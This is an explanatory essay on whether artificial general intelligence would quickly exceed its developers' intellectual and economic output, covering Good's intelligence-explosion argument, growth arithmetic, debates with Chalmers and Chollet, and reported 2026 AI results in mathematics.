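# Would artificial general intelligence quickly raise intellectual and economic output above its developers' level?

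## The claim, step by step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as a skilled person. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the companies trying to build AGI. Many people at these companies expect it to overtake its builders soon after it arrives, to solve problems humanity has not solved, and to make the economy grow several times faster than today.

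Whether the claim is right matters for both investment and policy. The idea of AGI has already steered trillions of dollars of investment, according to George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Governments also have to plan around some guess about its effects. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. If the gains are real but forty years off, much of that money was invested far too early, and hurried laws will address a problem that doesn't exist yet.

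### Good's argument

The reasoning goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician then working in Oxford. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities. So the machine "could design even better machines", there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would end up far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea that people later called the singularity. (Some later writers keep "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Good's passage needs only a rapid run of improvements,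 with each machine helping to build a better one.)

Good defines his machine as better than everyone at every intellectual activity, so it must also be better at designing machines. But the passage doesn't say how much each machine improves on the last. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, then after fifty generations the latest is more than a hundred times as good as the first. If improvements get harder to find, and the gains halve each time from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Both cases fit Good's premises, so his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong.

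Good also doesn't say in the passage how long a generation takes. Elsewhere, in a remark that organism.earth reproduces, he thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but they did not.

### Chatbots, agents and rival definitions of AGI

Today's best-known AI products run on large language models. Such a model contains billions of adjustable numbers, which developers tune on an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next word well. Good prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

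A chatbot is a product built on such a model. An agent is a chatbot with tools and more independence. A user sets a goal, and the system runs code or searches the web, feeds the results back into the model as new text, and repeats the process, sometimes for hours.

Are any of these AGI? That depends on the definition, and the choice of definition changes the answer to the larger question about output.

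OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of the claim about economic output follows almost directly from this definition. A system that does most paid work better than people will produce a great deal once firms use it, so the main open question is how soon they will.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a different bar: the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten abilities, gave each a tenth of the total score, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, got 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they mean human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score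 does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100 per cent and still fall short of the engineers who built it, because they know a great deal that a well-educated adult does not. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes a similar bar, "Competent AGI", from a paper that Merrie Morris led, as at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The people who build frontier AI systems are presumably well above that percentile at their own jobs.

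Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, that AGI is already here. They reason that no individual human has mastered every subject, so nobody should demand this of a machine. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they also leave speed, efficiency and profitability out of the definition, treating them as things general intelligence may produce. If they are right, people can already look up what AGI has done to output so far instead of having to forecast it.

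OpenAI has also come to use the term "AGI" more loosely. When it launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

The demanding definition, essentially all intellectual work at a skilled person's level, is close to that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who described a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion. The omission matters for economics because a large part of what people pay for still requires manual work, though the objection may be a quibble if it is only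 about the word "general".

### The six steps

One more term first. The developers' level is what the people who built a system can achieve, and it makes a big difference whether this means one engineer or the whole company. With that settled, the claim goes as follows:

1. AGI can do its developers' intellectual work, each job at least as well as the person who does it now.
2. Its owners can run many copies at high speed, so its total output exceeds that of the whole group that built it.
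3. The work includes AI research, so the system helps to design successors better than itself.
4. More researchers, and better ones, make more discoveries and solve problems that people have not solved.
5. The discoveries raise economic output.
6. All this takes years, not decades.

AI executives tend to assert parts of this claim. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would consist of many copies of a highly skilled AI, and he thinks it likely if scaling laws, the observed rise in capability with computing power, hold for another year or two. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* forecasts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that the loop of AI building better AI is already emerging across the industry.

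For science, he has imagined 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine squeezed into five to ten, as Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* recounts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an Amazon conference in 2026 that the next class of models would help people discover new science, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). And Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, ties scientific discovery to prosperity for everyone. (All of these people sell the product. That is a reason to check the steps, though not a reason to think them false.)

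### Where the chain can break

An AGI could match every engineer at the company in skill and still produce far less than they do as a group. This would happen if the company employed a thousand engineers but each copy of the AGI needed so much hardware that the company could afford only fifty. A system could also become faster than people before it became more skilled. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI before the large companies took up the term, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do on his own; it just does it faster.

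Or suppose the company can afford ten thousand copies. They still need computers to test their ideas, and if the supply of chips has not grown along with the number of researchers, most of the copies wait in a queue and new models arrive at about the old pace. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate name, Recursive AI, for a system that can run the whole cycle of AI research and development without people, and they say it may come before or after AGI.

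Better AI does not guarantee discoveries in other fields either. An AI researcher can test a new training method by running it and checking the score, but a doctor testing a new drug has to wait to see whether patients improve. AI systems could therefore become steadily better at building AI while medicine advances at about its old speed.

Discoveries, in turn, do not necessarily raise economic output. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. If the proof stands, it is a major intellectual result, but it makes almost no difference to the size of the economy that year. Even useful discoveries take time to raise output. Techno-Science gives the hypothetical example of AI systems that propose hundreds of promising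 materials for storing energy. Someone would then have to study how stable each one is, how it behaves in a battery, what it costs, and whether a factory can make it in quantity.

Finally, even a large rise in output can take decades. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect it to affect growth only with "long and variable lags".

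If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 per cent. The chance that output rises quickly by some route is higher, because not every step is necessary. An AGI that never improves itself could still make many discoveries, and one that discovers nothing could still raise economic output by doing ordinary paid work, such as accountancy or law, at a lower price than people charge. The failure of one step therefore weakens the claim but does not necessarily refute it, and intellectual output could rise quickly even if economic output does not.

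### Output, productivity and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists adjust it for inflation before comparing years. Productivity usually means labour productivity, which is output per hour of work.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, capital being machines, buildings, software and the like. A standard textbook formula is

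Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, A is TFP, and α is a number between zero and one that measures how strongly output responds to capital. For modest changes, the growth rates then add up: growth of Y equals growth of A, plus α times growth of K, plus (1 − α) times growth of L. Take a year in which output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours of work by 1.5 per cent, and set α at one third. Capital accounts for one percentage point and labour for another. The remaining point is TFP growth. Labour productivity rose by about 1.5 per cent in the same year.

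AI can affect several parts of this sum. A new domestic data centre adds to GDP and to capital during construction, even if its AI never does anything useful. If a firm uses chatbots to do the same work in fewer hours, its labour productivity rises. A free chatbot that helps a pupil with algebra barely shows up in the figures, and Moll and Imas concede that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI.

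People also confuse a higher level of output with a higher growth rate. Suppose AI makes the economy 20 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and the gain arrives over ten years. An economy that used to grow by 2 per cent a year grows by about 3.9 per cent a year for that decade, then returns to 2 per cent. The country is permanently richer, but this is not explosive growth. For growth to stay high, there must be new gains every year, and they must grow in proportion to the economy.

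Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that this implies. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, since 1.047 to the power of 15 is about 2. Becoming ten times as rich in that time takes 16.6 per cent a year.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly today's rate in advanced economies) | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
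| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

A later start raises the required growth rate. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6.1 per cent a year for the remaining ten. Amodei has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, which Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years.

### The objection from chatbots

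Chatbots are the closest thing to AGI anyone has built. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and its successors are far more capable, but growth in advanced economies is still around 2 per cent a year. If something close to AGI has hardly raised growth, it is unclear why AGI would multiply it.

A defender of the claim can reply that chatbots lack something AGI would have, or that four years is too short for the effects to show. The missing ability may be storing new long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Chen and colleagues can use only the second reply, because they say current language models already are AGI.

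## How a machine can exceed the people who built it

An AI system can exceed its developers in four ways: it can work faster, run as more copies than there are developers, do a single task better, or have better ideas. Working faster or in greater numbers doesn't require ability above the human level. Doing a single task better requires it only for that task. A pocket calculator, for example, does long division better than the engineers who designed it but is useless for almost everything else. Having better ideas is the hardest of the four, and most of the argument is about it.

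An AI with exactly one engineer's skill that works ten times as fast would do ten engineer-years of work in a year, more than that engineer but less than a team of fifty. Fifty copies of it would do 500 engineer-years, ten times the team's output, at least if the work divides neatly. The engineers could have had all the same ideas themselves, given more time. But intellectual output means results in a given time, so the AI would still exceed its developers' level as a group. The first two steps of the claim can therefore hold without any superhuman ability.

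Work doesn't always divide neatly, though. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes how Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people in a single game, although they coordinated in an online forum under four chess masters. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued for the intelligence explosion since the 1990s, blames the slowness of human speech, and copies of an AI could indeed exchange information much faster. But the game also suggests that thousands of weaker players don't add up to one excellent player. Copies help most where the work splits into pieces, such as looking for bugs in ten thousand files, and less where everything depends on one good judgement. The researcher François Chollet made a related point about science, which the programmer Willison (2024) quotes on his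 blog. Chollet said that science will slow down if people use language models to write a hundred times more low-quality papers.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She added notes longer than the article. Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. It had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that rules out new ideas, no machine can have a better one than the people who give it orders. (She did expect some effect on science. The longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine* includes her remark that putting a subject into a form the engine could handle would throw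 new light on the subject.)

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that machines often surprised him because he knew what instructions he had given but was wrong about what followed from them. This answers a careless reading of Lovelace, on which people must know what their instructions will produce. Anyone who can multiply can order a machine to multiply two 100-digit numbers without knowing the product. But surprise is weak evidence that a machine has exceeded its builder, since a broken machine is surprising too.

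Turing's better answer was to build a machine like a child's mind and teach it. He expected that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside the machine. He also compared minds to early nuclear reactors, where the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away if the reactor is small but keeps growing if it is large enough. Turing thought that most people respond to a new idea with less than one further idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could also develop a whole theory from one idea.

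Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that surpassed him at one narrow skill, playing checkers. It looked several moves ahead and scored each position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side. Samuel didn't know the right weights, so the program played against a copy of itself, compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to close the gap. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program after eight or ten hours of play. Samuel was only a modest player and experts could still beat the program, but he couldn't have written down the skill it had acquired.

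He did order every step the computer carried out, but those steps were a way of learning. Lovelace's sentence can therefore be true of every computer without limiting how well a computer performs.

### Whether human text sets a ceiling

The modern form of the objection is that a language model can at best match people, because it learns from what they write. A perfect predictor of human text would reproduce human mistakes too. If most people who write about some question get it wrong, the most likely next words are the wrong answer.

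In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill well. Using about a billion games from the website Lichess, they trained small models to predict the next move from the written record alone, without the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95 per cent against a player rated 1000, so the model trained on players rated up to 1000 played much better than any of them.

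It did so by pooling what the players knew. If four players in ten find the right move in a position and the other six each make a different mistake, a model that copies the players in proportion finds the right move 40 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, such a model can never beat its best teacher, because its average result is the average of its teachers' results. But developers can make a model choose the most likely move nearly every time, which they call sampling at a low temperature. The model then almost always plays the right move, as if the players had voted, because no single mistake is as common. Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to make a mistake that loses the game.

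The proof also applies to teachers who are each good at something different and guess at everything else. A language model is closer to this case, because it learns from doctors, lawyers and programmers.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players made choices that were too similar. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who does. They also warn that a model's ability to cancel out human errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

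I would add a limit on whom the models beat.

 

They beat each player individually, but it isn't clear that they would beat the same players voting on every move. Similarly, pooling knowledge can make an AI better than any one engineer without making it better than a company whose engineers already share what they know. But a language model pools the knowledge of far more people than any company employs.

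### Votes and shared mistakes

A majority vote can be right more often than any single voter. Say three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such advisers, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all the advisers read the same newspaper and believe whatever it prints, they are right or wrong together, and a majority of 101 is no more accurate than one adviser.

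Copies of one model fall somewhere between these cases. They have the same adjustable numbers, so they share every misconception the model picked up in training. Given the same question, their answers differ only because each copy picks its words partly at random. Suppose the model has learned something false on 30 per cent of questions, so that every copy gets them wrong, and that each copy is right six times in seven on the rest. A single copy is right 60 per cent of the time, as before. A thousand copies voting are right about 70 per cent of the time, and adding more doesn't help, because voting can't correct a misconception that every copy shares.

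A mixture of models from different companies should do somewhat better, although these models learn from much of the same text.

### Search and answers that a computer can check

Extra copies of a system help far more when a reliable test can identify a correct answer. If each attempt at a problem has only a 1 per cent chance of success, a vote among the copies would probably settle on a wrong answer. But 500 independent attempts will include at least one right answer more than 99 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.99^500 is about 0.993, and a computer that can check each attempt can find it. Producing many candidates and keeping one that passes is a simple form of search, and it can find answers nobody knew beforehand, as long as somebody knows how to recognise them. Chess programs also search, by looking through enormous numbers of possible continuations.

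Reinforcement learning can make a model reliable at problems it first solved only by luck. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. An answer that used to come up once in a hundred attempts may then come up half the time, and developers can move on to harder problems. The problems have to get harder gradually, because if the model never finds a right answer, there is nothing to reinforce. The marks don't depend on what a person would have written, so nothing in the procedure limits the model to the human level.

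Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Unlike the original AlphaGo, which started from a large store of human games, AlphaGo Zero started from scratch. According to the MIRI reply, it reached a level far above any human after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't surpass people at reasoning or scientific investigation in the same way.

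One reason a program can surpass its developers at Go is that the rules determine who won, immediately and with very little computation, so the program can learn from millions of games. Some intellectual work can also be checked this way. Computers can run software against tests and check formal proofs line by line, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes a formally verifiable result by an unreleased version of Claude on a bound related to the Riemann Hypothesis. But nobody can quickly check whether a pension reform will hold up for thirty years, or whether a research programme deserves a decade of a laboratory's time.

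Developers can ask people to rate such answers instead. The model then learns to produce what raters approve of, but raters can't reward an idea whose merit they don't see. This may put a ceiling on the model's ability, probably somewhat above what the raters could write themselves, because people often recognise a good idea that they would never have had. Skill from checkable problems might also carry over. For example, practice at finding gaps in proofs could help the model find gaps in a policy paper. Developers have to find out by experiment how far such skill carries over.

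### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as explicit premises, so a critic has to choose which one to reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is a lower bar than AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+, unless disaster, unwillingness or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

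The step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, since a more exact copy would only match the original more closely. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

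Language models have supported his claim so far, as the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 illustrates. But a method can be extendible only up to a point. As models get better at predicting human text, their output may approach the best human writing and then stop improving, just as a perfect copy of a brain would be no cleverer than the original. In that case, the step to AI+ depends heavily on search and checkable answers, and it should come earlier in programming than in politics.

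Chalmers's argument from AI+ to AI++ depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes his later wording: an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that these systems can design. Chalmers admits that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if the gains shrink with each generation, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. In its favour, he suggests that a relatively small advantage in ability over the average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Babbage had designed a computer a century earlier and several other groups were working on computers in Turing's day. Turing's achievement therefore also depended a good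 deal on when he lived and what he could build on.

Intelligence also has no natural unit. If three generations of machines score 100, 110 and 121 on some test, each gain is 10 per cent. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 2, 2.041 and 2.083, and the gain shrinks from 2.07 to 2.03 per cent, so the thesis holds only on the first scale. Chalmers knows this and asks for a measure that fits ordinary intuitions about intelligence, but he also offers a version that doesn't use the word. It starts with one ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and then asks which other abilities rise with it. This version is better for questions about output, since people can measure how much working software a system produces. Chalmers leaves open how closely the other abilities would follow.

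Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence. If AI systems with human skill took two years to double the speed of computers, the next doubling would take one year, the next six months, and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years. He notes that physical limits rule this out, but thinks a large rise in speed could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if the gains in intelligence tapered off.

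### Chollet's objection

Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, rejects this line of argument because he thinks most of what lets an engineer solve problems is outside the engineer's head, in language, books, computers and other people. In the 2017 essay to which Yudkowsky replied, he argued that a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He concluded that, since it takes a civilisation to build a superhuman AI, the AI could no more build its own superior than any one person can. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology.

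Chollet is right that the engineers depend on civilisation, but an AGI would too. It would have learned from much of civilisation's written record and would use the same software libraries and data centres as the engineers. This shared dependence gives no reason to expect the AGI to be less capable than they are. The claim also requires the AGI to outdo only the people who built it, not all of humanity.

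He also argued that people with exceptional IQs don't solve the world's major unsolved problems, so extra intelligence must achieve less than its admirers think. Yudkowsky answered that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. The differences among humans are small compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and nobody could have predicted the Moon landings by studying the cleverest chimpanzee. This refutes the inference, but it doesn't show how much a bigger gap would achieve.

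Chollet's argument about bottlenecks has held up better. Chollet, in *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an excerpt from a podcast, accepts that people can accelerate any process of solving problems. But when they improve one part of a system, he says, another part becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky had imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster while their computers stay as they are, and he guessed that progress might speed up fifty times. If a share s of the work doesn't speed up at all, the overall gain is

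1 / (s + (1 − s)/1000)

and a fifty-fold gain requires s to be about 2 per cent. If researchers spend 20 per cent of a project waiting for experiments, the gain is about five-fold, and if they spend half of it waiting, the gain is about two-fold. Faster thinkers would probably choose smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky says, and so wait less. Even a two-fold gain would put the AI above its developers' level, but nobody would call it an explosion.

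In January 2025 Willison quoted Chollet's view that a system which passes ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles Chollet designed, shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, in which models learn to predict text, had plateaued on true generalisation. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026, with game-like puzzles that a system must work out as it goes, the best models scored below 1 per cent. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports his remark that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up.

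By Chollet's own standard, real progress has come quickly, though this is little evidence about bottlenecks outside the model. He doesn't seem to object to self-improvement itself. According to a possibly inaccurate automatic summary on Summify of one of his talks, his laboratory is aiming for recursive self-improvement with no people in the loop.

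## What chatbots have and have not achieved in research

If models can surpass people wherever a computer can check their answers, they should do so in mathematics long before biology or economics. Results from 2026 fit this prediction so far. Chatbots and similar unreleased models settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Their results in other fields are harder to interpret, partly because they take longer to check.

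### Questions with known answers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose authors already know the answers. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on those problems in September. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated.

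Probably no engineer at OpenAI could match that score alone, because the problems come from many branches of mathematics and even a professional knows only a few of them well. So chatbots probably answer set mathematics questions better than any one of their developers. But a set question comes with much help, because someone has already decided that it is worth asking, knows that it has an answer, and can mark the attempt at once.

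### Open problems

Epoch's other test uses unsolved problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks them, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially hard and interesting. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The AI gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet connection, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

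*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AIs under these rules. GPT-6 Astra, which could answer nearly every Tier 4 question, solved only two of the 68 conjectures (3 per cent). The two solutions still have some value, since Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The whole run cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 for each conjecture Astra solved.

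The low score is also weak evidence of what stronger models can do. By 29 October, Epoch AI had counted solutions to 17 of the 68 conjectures, regardless of who found them, and many came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

OpenAI had attempted a far more famous problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model more capable than Astra, constructed a flow that does reach infinite speed in a finite time. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force pushes it, which Clay's rules allow.

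The agents took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The OpenAI researchers estimated the cost at millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

In October, OpenAI published results from a much cheaper kind of search, releasing 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to thezvi (2026, *New Math from OpenAI*), the staff had mostly given the model a single prompt per problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026, *On mass-produced math*) very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

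That figure probably understates the cost of each success, because OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. If the model used as much computing on each failure as on each success, each success cost about eleven times as much, or between $1,000 and $11,000. OpenAI also claims full solutions to only 63 per cent of the 372, with special cases solved in another 27 per cent, so the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. But even $11,000 is far less than the salary of a mathematician who spends a year on one problem.

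One of these results concerns the Riemann Hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that gets thinner further up. OpenAI's model excluded them from a strip of constant width, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have worked through this proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), but not through most of the others.

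Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude followed with a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of Clay's prize problems by the end of the year.

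These results go well beyond what any single developer can do. The Navier–Stokes result also goes beyond what the developers had done as a group, since OpenAI employs mathematicians and none of them had solved the problem. The claim's fourth step, that better researchers solve problems people have not solved, already holds for parts of mathematics without AGI.

### What a machine check settles

Lean checks each proof mechanically, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But it would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

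The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was the easy part to check, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had reviewed it carefully. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof by the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain these tools, reports that dozens of volunteers compiled the code and that two independent programs confirmed it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Together, these checks are about the strongest evidence there can be that a theorem is true.

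Few other results have been checked as thoroughly. The Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof passes verification, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and is in no hurry to finish its review.

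On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, a blowup without any outside force. A key step depends on numerical data they have not yet released, so the result is still only a claim.

About 42 per cent of the 372 main results in the October release, or roughly 156, come with a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had ruined the central argument, and it repaired fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

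Little had changed by late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious. About 156 is therefore a reasonable starting count of new correct results, with the rest treated as probable. Even the 156 need some caution, because Leech and colleagues noted a few days after the release that nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems.

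Lean also can't tell whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had found solutions that people had already published. (Finding them was useful, but they added nothing to what humanity knew.)

Checking a proof also doesn't explain it. Mathematicians value a proof partly for ideas they can use elsewhere, and nobody has read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's. He published a short outline of the argument, but experts in the field can't make sense of it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Mathematicians can now rely on the theorem and the many results that assumed it, but they can't use any new methods the proof may contain until somebody extracts them.

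### Who did the work

OpenAI's staff helped the Navier–Stokes agents. The staff began the project after hearing a rumour that other people had solved two of Clay's prize problems, which gave them some reason to think such problems were within reach. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a disproof. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the same question for a fluid without viscosity, and solved it. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

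People chose the problem and reallocated resources, much as the head of a laboratory does, and the agents did the mathematics. The agents still deserve most of the credit for the proof, but 10,000 agents without that direction might have taken longer or failed.

The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were working on related equations and had kept drafts in Codex. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before publication. In its September account, OpenAI added that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. The company also says that an internal investigation found Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training, but both this and the September statement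 are the company's word about its own data.

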